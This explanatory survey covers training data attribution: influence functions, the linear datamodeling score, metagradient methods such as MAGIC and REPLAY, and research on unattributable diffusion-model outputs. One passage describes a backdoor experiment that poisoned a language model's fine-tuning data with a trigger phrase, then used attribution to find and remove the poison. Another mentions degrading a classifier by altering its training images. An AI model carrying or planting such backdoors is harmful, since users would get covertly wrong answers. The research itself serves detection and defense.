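# Can a single AI output be traced to specific training examples?

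## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution assigns responsibility for a model's output to parts of its training data. A language model starts out as a large collection of random numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm processes text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The resulting parameters aren't labeled with the documents that influenced them. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the uses of attribution: choosing training data, tracing facts to their origin, finding examples that an attacker planted, and paying the people whose data went into a model.

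Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii". Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* to illustrate fact tracing, their term for identifying the training examples that taught a model to make a particular assertion. The model may have been trained on the sentence "Obama was born in Hawaii", or it may have combined "Obama was born in Honolulu" with what it had learned about Honolulu. Even for a simple fact, someone who asks which document an output came from may want to know which text matches it, which text caused it, or how much credit each text deserves, and these questions can lead to different documents.

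### A matching text, a cause, a share of credit

A matching text is the easiest to find. Search engines have long used a formula called BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet in Akyürek and colleagues' tests on real facts, it found the sentences stating a fact more reliably than attribution methods that did. But BM25 would return the same list for any model, even one that wasn't trained on those documents.

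Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared finding passages that state a fact with finding passages that influence the model's answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. For each of about 5,400 facts, they retrieved ten passages with BM25, a text-matching method, and ten with TrackStar, their own estimator of influence. BM25's ten included a passage stating the fact in about 85% of cases, TrackStar's in about 52%. They then gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, BM25's by 0.83%. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was the biography of a professor in California also called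 Alemayehu; the model may have guessed the city from the name. An extra step at the end of training differs from the effect a passage had during the original training, so the experiment doesn't show what first taught the model each fact. It does show that a passage can state a fact without moving the model much toward it, and that a passage can move the model toward a fact without stating it.

Assigning credit means dividing it among the documents that contributed to an output. If two identical documents were the only sources for Obama's birthplace, a model trained without one would still learn the fact from the other, so removing either document alone would make no difference. Because of this redundancy, a payment scheme based on removing one document at a time would pay neither author, which would be hard to defend. Methods based on the Shapley value, which Deng and colleagues class among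 the "weighted marginal contribution" methods, average what a document adds over many possible subsets of the training data, and would give each document half the credit.

### Cause as a counterfactual

Most of the research takes the causal reading. Its simplest form is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query after retraining the model without one unit. A unit is the piece of data that receives credit, such as a document, an image, or all of one author's works. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made this the starting point for modern work by asking how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. Measuring this effect directly requires retraining the model once for each unit, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call infeasible at the scale of large language models.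 For the model that Chang and colleagues trained, it would require 365 million training runs.

Leave-one-out sounds like a complete definition, but it leaves things open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence as a counterfactual quantity that depends on three choices:

- The behavior is the number that stands for the output. It could be the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of "Hawaii" falls. It could be the logit, the raw score "Hawaii" gets before the model turns scores into probabilities, or the margin by which "Hawaii" beats the next-best answer.
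- The intervention is what happens to the training example. Someone deletes it, or gives it more weight.
- The training process is how a new model arises from the altered data: a full retraining, a return to the best fit from where the old model stood, or a single update step.

With these in place, the influence of training example k on query q is

influence(q, k) = average of [ B(new model) − B(old model) ],

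where B is the behavior and the average runs over any randomness in training.

Li and colleagues then measured how much the choices matter, in a setting simple enough to compute the answers exactly. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and multinomial logistic regression, a classifier whose training has a single best solution here. Each run had 20,000 training images, 1,000 queries, and 1,000 candidate images to rank by influence. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of candidates in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

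| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss and margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behavior | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Deletion and a tiny added weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Deletion and a large added weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One update step and five | 0.957 | 98% |
| Training process | One update step and a return to the best fit | 0.043 | 52% |

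Some changes hardly affect the ranking, while others, like the one in the last row, leave the two rankings almost unrelated. The return to the best fit in that row is calculated with a formula for a very small change, so it is slightly less exact than the rest. A small convolutional network trained on photographs gave similar figures, 0.501 for loss against logit and 0.058 for the last comparison.

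These differences come from having different targets, not from estimation error, which is the gap between an estimate and its own target. More computing or a better formula can shrink estimation error, but no amount of computing will bring the loss ranking and the logit ranking together, because each is already correct for its own target. Li and colleagues measured estimation error separately by holding the three choices fixed and comparing shortcut formulas with exact results. For most behaviors, the shortcuts got worse as the change to the model got larger. When two attribution methods disagree about a query, it is therefore worth checking whether they share a target before deciding that one is inaccurate.

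The choice of behavior also has practical consequences. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had poisoned so that a trigger phrase in a certain context would produce a wrong answer. The attack worked 81% of the time. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn, which follows an example's effect across saved stages of training, deleted the top 500, and retrained. They did this for two behaviors, using the same model, data and attribution method. When the behavior was the logit of the wrong answer, attack success fell to about 5%, as low as when they deleted exactly the poisoned examples. When it was the loss on the explanation part of the response, attack success stayed at about 80%.

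### The influence function

Since nobody can retrain once per example, most methods start from the influence function, a formula that estimates without retraining how a query responds to a small change in one example's weight. For a training example z and a query q, with loss L as the behavior, it is

influence of z on q = − ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the example's gradient. It measures how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter changes, which determines the direction in which training on z moves the parameters. If the model already fits z perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and training on z barely changes the model.

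H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts a pull on the parameters into a change in them. Where the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, the loss curves steeply and a given pull moves them only slightly. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. The query's gradient, ∇L(q), then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the query. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces loss, so if z and q pull the same way, extra weight on z lowers the loss on q. To estimate the effect of deleting z instead of giving it extra weight, one multiplies by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Some papers, including the one by Sindlinger and colleagues,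 drop the minus sign and score deletion, so a positive score can mean opposite things in two papers.

A model with one parameter, which predicts the same number for every input, can illustrate the calculation. If it is trained on the examples 2, 4 and 9 with half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is their mean, 5. If the behavior being traced is the prediction itself, the query's gradient is 1. The curvature is also 1. The gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula gives −1 × 1 × −4 = 4 per unit of extra weight on that example, or −4/3 for deleting it. The predicted new output is therefore 3.67, while retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it assumes a small change to the data and this deletion removes a third of it. With 1,000 examples, the formula would miss only a thousandth of the true change.

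The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Deng and colleagues trace it to work by Frank Hampel in 1974. The statisticians Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed it for regression around 1980, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017, using methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. They first tested it on handwritten digits with logistic regression. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining. For a small convolutional network, they instead compared the formula's predictions with the results of removing an image and continuing training from the finished parameters. In the terms of Li and colleagues, this is a different training process from starting over.

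That substitution matters because the derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it exactly. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Computation is a separate obstacle, since a model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and the estimators that run on large models all replace it with something easier to compute.

### How to score an attribution method

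Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is a poor test of an attribution method, because an example can look relevant without having had any effect. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed judging methods by their predictions, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the query's value for each model. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it gave the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded values. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance.

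Suppose a method gives four documents, A to D, scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0 for the Hawaii query. A and B are near-copies that both state the fact, and the tester draws four subsets of two documents each.

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "Hawaii" after retraining | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
| A and C | 7 | 2 | 64% | 1 |
| B and D | 4 | 3 | 57% | 3 |
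| C and D | 2 | 4 | 10% | 4 |

The ranks differ by one in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

The invented numbers also show two weaknesses. The method got A and B wrong because adding scores counts the near-copies twice. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also describes this known fault of additive scores. Because only the order counts, the method was not penalized for missing the drop from 57% to 10% in the last row, where its sums fell only from 4 to 2.

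Park and colleagues average the score over many queries and find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable figure. Retraining that many models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS cannot evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint, meaning one saved set of parameters. The test uses only newly trained models, so a high score is evidence about what a training recipe tends to produce from different data, while the person asking about Hawaii usually has one particular model in mind.

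### Three senses of "tractable", two kinds of access

Whether attribution is tractable depends on what the word means, and it has at least three meanings here.

Tracing an output to training data can mean answering a question that has a definite answer, but only once somebody has chosen a behavior, an intervention and a training process. The leave-one-out effect is then a definite number, or a definite average if the process includes training randomness. Training randomness is the variation between runs on the same data that comes from initialization, data order and hardware.

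Tracing an output to training data can mean being able to work out from the available records how particular examples affected it. In the earlier model with one parameter, someone who has only the number 5 cannot tell whether the training data was 2, 4 and 9 or 1, 5 and 9. They therefore cannot work out what deleting the 2 would have done, or even whether the data included a 2.

It can also mean that someone can afford to compute the answer. A developer who kept everything could in principle find the leave-one-out effect of each of 365 million passages, but could not pay for the computation. The Fashion-MNIST experiments were possible in all three senses, which is why Li and colleagues chose such a small model.

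Investigators differ in which records they have. One with training-record access has the full dataset, the code, the data order and the random seeds, and can rerun training. One with weights-only access has the trained model and perhaps some candidate data, but no record of the run. Access to saved checkpoints falls in between. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that losing the record changes the question. With only the final model, there is no clear way to "go back in time" and find what an example contributed, so they ask how sensitive the model is to the example now. Their standard for measuring this is to train the finished model further, once on the full data and once without the example, and average the difference in output over several random orders. This quantity is well defined, but it need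 not equal the example's original contribution. The model could have learned a fact from an example early in training, yet removing that example might make no difference now because a thousand later documents repeated the fact.

Outsiders can use many commercial models only by sending them questions through an interface. Zhang and colleagues studied attribution under this limit, assuming the outsider has the training data. They found that a trained stand-in model gave attribution scores close to those of the real model if both belonged to the same family of architectures. Stand-ins from a different family failed, even when trained to imitate the real model's answers. Without the training data, an outsider can't divide credit among examples but can still attempt membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training set.

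There are four main positions on whether a single output can be traced. Some researchers hold that every output's causes are computable, since anyone with the training records can compute a metagradient, the derivative of a query through the whole training run with respect to each example's weight. Others hold that most outputs have no single source, and cite attribution decay, the finding that removing one example affects generated samples less as the training set grows. A third group would divide credit into shares among sets of examples, such as the works of one author. A fourth would have developers build models that record their sources from the start, so that nobody needs to reconstruct them afterwards.

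## The case that every output's causes can be computed

Researchers who hold that every output's causes can be computed start from the fact that training is a computer program. Given the same data, code, data order and random seeds, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the program produces the same model every time. If someone deletes one document, or a thousand, and reruns the program, the result is again one specific model. The difference between the probabilities the two models assign to "Hawaii" is therefore a definite number, no matter how much the model compresses its data or how many other documents state the same fact.

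*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this setting single-model attribution. Most earlier methods predict an average over many training runs. The data can't explain the variation between runs, so the paper counts it as irreducible error. This error is zero once the seeds are fixed. The remaining problem is to find the effects of all the examples without retraining for each one.

### Example weights as inputs

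The method needs a way to remove an example by degrees, so each training example gets a weight that multiplies its loss during training. At weight 1 the example counts as usual, at weight 0 it has no effect, and at 0.9 it pulls on the parameters nine-tenths as hard. If w is the list of all the weights, A is the whole training procedure and B is the behavior of interest, then

f(w) = B(A(w))

is the query as a function of the weights. The metagradient is the list of derivatives of f with respect to each weight, taken at the point where every weight is 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use the term more broadly, for the derivative with respect to any choice made before training, such as the learning rate.

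The influence function estimates the same derivative from the final parameters alone. The metagradient is calculated from the steps that training took, so it doesn't require assuming that training reached a single best fit.

### Backward through every step

Training passes through a series of states. Each state contains the parameters and any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and each step turns one state and one batch of examples into the next state. The calculation goes through the steps in reverse:

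1. At the finished model, compute how the query responds to a small change in each number in the final state.
2. Load the state before the last step and the batch that the step used. For each example in the batch, compute how a little extra weight would have changed the result of the step, and through it the query. Add this to the example's score.
3. Compute how the query responds to a small change in the state before that step.
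4. Repeat for the step before, until the start of training.

An example that training used several times collects a contribution from each use.

The model that predicts one number for every input can again serve as an example. This time it starts at 0, sees the training examples 2, 4 and 9 once each in that order, and moves its prediction halfway toward each. The prediction goes from 0 to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. Each step halves the contributions of all earlier steps.

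| Step | Example | Move | Share left at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

Deleting the 4 should therefore lower the prediction by 0.75, to 5, and retraining without it does give 5. In a real network, a large matrix replaces the share in the fourth column, and some effects grow from step to step instead of shrinking.

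The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order. Storing every intermediate quantity would take terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits, according to Engstrom and colleagues. Storing only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. With Adam, a common optimizer, each state has three numbers per parameter, or about 96 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at four bytes per number. Storing the states from a million training steps would take 96,000 terabytes.

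The REPLAY algorithm stores a few states and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state, divides it into k shorter segments, and repeats this on the last of those until it has k consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those states, deletes them, and moves to the preceding stretch. For T steps, this takes storage for roughly k × logₖ T states and 1 + logₖ T runs of training. With a million steps and k = 100, the logarithm is 3, so REPLAY would store about 300 states, or 29 terabytes, and go through training four times. This gives the same derivative as storing every state, provided that rerunning a segment reproduces the original states. To reproduce them, an investigator needs the data order and seeds as well as the data.

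### Predicting removals with MAGIC

MAGIC is Ilyas and Engstrom's method for turning the metagradient into predictions. If gᵢ is the metagradient's entry for example i, the prediction for a model trained without a set S of examples is

f without S ≈ f − (sum of gᵢ over the examples in S).

One metagradient is enough to make this prediction for every possible set, but only for one query.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, training only an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. For each model, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained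 with the same seeds, and compared the resulting losses with MAGIC's predictions. They measured the losses on 50 test images for ResNet-9, 50 test passages for GPT-2, and 32 exam questions for Gemma-2B.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The comparison methods were TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear model around its final parameters, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in the influence function. The better of the two scored 0.25 on ResNet-9, and neither did better than chance on Gemma-2B. On GPT-2, MAGIC's LDS was again close to 1 for small removals. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

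The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They estimate an average over training runs, while the test measures a single run, so part of the gap may come from the difference in targets that Li and colleagues describe. But a score of 0.96 is high in itself, and other uses of metagradients also suggest that they track real causes. Engstrom and colleagues used them to damage a CIFAR-10 classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best previous attack had only reduced it to 91%.

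### What a query costs

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish 7.2 × 10²³ operations in 50 hours. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query would therefore take between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or six to ten days on the same chips. Five hundred queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

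Retraining without each document in turn would take 15 billion runs if the average document has 1,000 tokens. For a single query, MAGIC can even be faster than the approximate methods. On CIFAR-10, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's computing time rises in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely rises.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the computation needed for large sets of queries. The backward calculation starts from the query's gradient at the finished model, and every operation after that is linear, so starting from the sum of two queries' gradients gives the sum of their scores. One pass can therefore compute the scores for a weighted mixture of all the queries. An additional forward pass through training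 then measures how much each query's scores overlap with the mixture's. The method estimates a query's scores by finding the combination of the mixtures' scores that comes closest to the true ones.

The choice of mixtures matters, because queries differ enormously in how strongly the training data affects them. In a test with 1,000 images, a quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the total squared influence. A method that minimizes total error can do very well on those and learn almost nothing about the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore offer one rule, MAGE, for minimizing total error, and another, SPELL, that gives every query equal importance. These are SPELL's LDS figures for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed:

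| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model with 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact, one per query) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenfold saving thus loses more than half of the accuracy. At the scale of the 8-billion-parameter example, 50 backward passes would still take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, not counting the forward passes. Mixing also doesn't help someone with only one query, which still requires a whole pass.

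### Deleting an example is not a small change

A derivative describes a tiny change in a weight, but deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. In the one-parameter example, the scores predict each single deletion exactly, but not the deletion of both the 2 and the 4. They predict 5.75 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 4.75, while retraining on the 9 alone gives 4.5. Without the 2, the parameter is further from 4 when the model trains on the 4, so that step moves it more and the 4 matters more than its score indicates.

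The same thing happens in real models. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the exact metagradients for ResNet-9 scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. These removals were random, which is probably the easy case. An artist who wants to know how much their work influenced a model is asking about a set of closely related images, and Gunn points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) that adding up individual scores can fail badly for such sets. More computing can't fix this, because the metagradient is already exact.

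Gunn corrects for this by including higher-order terms, which describe how examples interact. In the one-parameter example, the second-order term for the 2 and the 4 is −0.25, exactly the missing amount. But a dataset of a billion documents has about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs, so nobody can compute and store all the terms. Gunn instead trains the model many times while tracking how it would respond if all the example weights shifted together in a random direction. Each run yields the first, second and further derivatives along its direction. Combining the results from many directions gives an estimate for any chosen set of examples. The training runs don't depend on the query, so a developer could do them in advance and then answer questions without going through training again.

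Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training is "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. By the proof's formulas, guaranteeing an error of at most one-tenth (in units that depend on how stable training is) with 99% confidence takes about 82,000 directions, each requiring more computation than an ordinary training run. Gunn's experiment used only 500 directions. It tested microgpt, a minimal language model trained for 1,000 steps on people's names. Gunn deleted the 18 names containing an "x" and predicted the loss on the name "max". Higher-order predictions came closer to the retrained model's loss than first-order ones did. Gunn calls the experiments "extremely minimal" and did not examine whether larger models are equally stable.

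The first-order scores are good enough for some purposes. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations people should record next when teaching a robot. It averages the scores over all demonstrations of a task, collects more of the task with the best average, and recalculates, because the scores hold only near the current dataset. The resulting robots did better than those trained on data chosen by experienced roboticists.

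### Training must respond smoothly

The derivative is only useful if f changes smoothly with the weights. If doubling a small change in a weight doesn't roughly double the effect but produces a completely different one, no simple formula will predict the effect of a deletion. In ordinary training, f often doesn't change smoothly. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the derivatives were infinite.

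They responded by changing how they trained the models. To measure smoothness, they trained a model three times: on the original data, on data altered slightly in a random direction, and on data altered twice as much. They then checked whether the parameters kept moving the same way. ResNet-9 became smoother when they widened the network, moved its normalization layers and scaled down its final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant to a denominator in the Adam optimizer that can otherwise get close to zero. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, though the data used in those steps then gets no scores.

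These fixes did not work for a longer training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on an equal mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to blocks of 512 tokens. For a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, 45% of the scores overflowed. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over the whole run, growth at that rate would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰, and the largest number standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10³⁸. When they capped the derivative at each step, the scores became finite but barely predicted the results of retraining, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. These figures are rough because they rely on only 12 retrained models per seed, but they are far below 0.96. Stronger damping stopped the model from learning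 arithmetic at all.

Better arithmetic probably wouldn't solve the problem. The largest score that didn't overflow was about 5 × 10³⁰, and deleting one block of text can't change a loss by nearly that much. Even a perfectly computed derivative of that size would be useless for predicting the deletion's effect. The deletion still has a definite effect, but the method that takes a practical amount of compute fails to calculate it.

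MAGIC did work over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, continued training from each for 100 steps, and scored only the data in those steps. The LDS was 0.99 for three stretches and 0.86 for the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve the test problems. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Scores for a short stretch can't measure the effect of a document the model read 20,000 steps earlier.

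### An answer about one run

Reversing the data order in the one-parameter example changes both the final prediction and the examples' scores. If the model trains on 9, then 4, then 2, it ends at 3.125 instead of 5.75. The score of the 2 goes from 0.25 to −1.125, which means that it now lowers the prediction instead of raising it.

Lee and colleagues found that block scores in language models depend heavily on the run. When they scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from runs with different seeds were no more closely correlated. Broader patterns were consistent across runs, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects.

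Ilyas and Engstrom see this as a reason to study one run at a time, since the question is often about one particular model. Averaging the scores over many seeds would answer the more general question. Their reply is a good one for an investigator examining a released model. It is less helpful to an author who wants to be paid according to the score, since the amount could depend on where the shuffling put their work.

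### The distance to frontier pretraining

No test of these methods comes close to the scale of pretraining a large language model. The largest model Ilyas and Engstrom tested was Gemma-2B, but they traced only the fine-tuning of an adapter. Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model was trained on a billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the 8-billion-parameter example would take 1.4 million times as many.

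Defenders of the method can point out that it takes a modest multiple of the compute used for training, whatever the size of the model. Objections about the number of training steps are harder to answer. The first two rows below come from Chen and colleagues, the third from Ilyas and Engstrom, and the last two from Lee and colleagues. The first four figures are for random removals of 1% of the data.

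| Training covered by the scores | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of a language model with 92 million parameters | 256 | 0.995 |
| Whole training of ResNet-9, longer version | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| Whole training of ResNet-9, shorter version | 600 | 0.96 |
| Short stretches of training, language model with 152 million parameters | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Whole training of a language model with 86 million parameters, derivative capped | 30,518 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

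The models and data differ, so the effect of length can't be isolated from the table. Every success covers 2,000 steps or fewer, but a run on 15 trillion tokens takes a million steps if each batch has 15 million tokens. Metagradients would work at that length only if someone found a way of training that stays smooth throughout and still produces a capable model. Lee and colleagues looked for such a method at 30,000 steps by varying the damping, but none of the settings they tried both let the model learn arithmetic and kept the full-run scores stable. They leave open whether another optimizer would.

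## The case that most outputs have no single source

Even a perfect calculation of each training example's effect on an output might show that every effect was small. Dai and Gifford (2026) argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that this often happens in image generators trained on enough data. They hold a unit of training data responsible for an output only if, all else being equal, the model would have produced a different output without it. They call an output unattributable if removing any single unit would leave it unchanged.

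This is the leave-one-out test, applied to the generated image instead of to a loss. Dai defends it in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), arguing that if removing some data changes nothing, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". The standard is strict, because neither of two near-copies counts as affecting the output if the other remains when one is removed.

### The counterfactual radius

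A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, following a text prompt if there is one. When Dai and Gifford compare two models, they give both the same prompt and noise, so any difference between the pictures comes from the models.

Let y be the picture from the full model, and yᵢ the picture the model would have generated without unit i. The counterfactual radius is the largest distance between y and any of these alternatives:

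radius(y) = largest distance(y, yᵢ) over all units i.

Suppose omitting one artist changes a picture by 11 units of distance, and omitting any other artist changes it by at most 3. The radius is then 11, and the first artist is a good candidate for the source. If the radius were 0.5, no artist would be a good candidate.

Dai and Gifford measure distance in two main ways. Pixel distance compares two pictures' color values point by point. Semantic distance compares numerical summaries of what the pictures show, which a separate model called OpenCLIP produces. Two photographs of the same dog in different positions would have a large pixel distance but a small semantic distance.

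A radius of exactly zero is rare because small uncontrolled differences nearly always alter a few color values. Dai and Gifford therefore look for small radii, without fixing a cutoff. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the study, they wrote that the right cutoff depends on the context. Whether outputs are "often" unattributable is thus partly a judgment about how much change matters.

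### A model with removable parts

Measuring the radius by retraining would take one training run per unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this by building a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models trained separately on different, overlapping parts of the data. At each step of generation, every model predicts how to remove the noise, and the ensemble uses the average prediction. To remove a unit, they switch off every model trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest.

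The parts of the data have to overlap in such a way that removing one unit doesn't remove another. Each unit gets a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component. A 1 in the third place means that the third component trains on that unit. All codewords are different, and all contain the same number of 1s. Four components are enough for six units:

| Unit | Codeword | Components that train on it | Components left after its removal |
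|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 has trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so the other five units all still have some influence. The same is true when any other unit is removed. Each unit has two components and no two units have the same codeword, so every remaining unit has at least one component that is still on.

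There are six ways to choose two components out of four. For larger ensembles, the number of ways to choose half the components nearly doubles with each component added, so the number of components needed grows only logarithmically with the number of units. Most ensembles in the 2024 version had 22 components, which is enough for 705,432 units, and 33 would be enough for a billion.

Gifford told MIT that this is the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. It is exact because the remaining components never trained on the deleted unit. But it only works on a model built this way. A conventional image generator is a single network trained on all the data, so it has no components to switch off.

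The ensembles do generate usable pictures. Dai and Gifford compared them with 24 single diffusion models trained on the same data, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for which lower is better. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. With little training data, the ensembles' pictures were blurry and scored worse than the single models', but with a lot of data they scored better. In the 2024 version, an ensemble trained on 256 handwritten digits scored 6.2, against 4.5 for a single model. With 8,192 digits, the ensemble scored 2.0 and the single model 3.7.

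### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images each. The images came from seven public collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), celebrity faces (CelebA), faces from museum artworks (MetFaces), and other artworks (ArtBench). They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged the radii.

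The average radius fell as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, which means multiplying the amount of data by a given factor always divides the radius by a fixed factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance. An R² of 1 would mean training set size perfectly predicted the average radius (on a logarithmic scale), so a good deal of the variation for semantic distance has other causes.

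Sixteen ensembles used a single image as the unit, six used all the pictures of one person, and two used all the works of one artist. In all three groups, the radii were significantly smaller at the largest training size than at the smallest. The evidence for artists is the weakest because it compares only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000. In the 2024 version, the two sets of artworks came from different collections, MetFaces and ArtBench, so the kind of picture changed along with the amount of data.

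Some outputs were completely unattributable. Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white, so two pictures could match exactly. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) stayed the same in every pixel whichever group of training digits they omitted. The 2024 version gives the same figures and describes the setup, which had 190 random groups of about 316 digits each and an ensemble of 20 components, each trained on about a tenth of the data. These numbers imply that removing a group would switch off two of the 20 components, compared with half in the main experiments. The test was therefore harder than omitting single digits because each omission removed hundreds of them, but easier because most of the ensemble stayed on.

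### The checks

The radius could shrink for less interesting reasons. With more data, each unit is a smaller share of the total. In most of the ensembles, training also used each image fewer times when the training set was larger. Dai and Gifford ran further experiments to rule out these explanations. The p-value in the table is an upper limit on the probability of seeing a drop this large in the radius if the amount of data made no difference. Where pixel and semantic distance gave different limits, the table shows the weaker one.

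| Check | Collection | Numbers of images compared | p-value below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, no ensemble | Digits | 256 and 1,024 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Text prompts | Faces | 712 and 162,770 | 10⁻²¹ |
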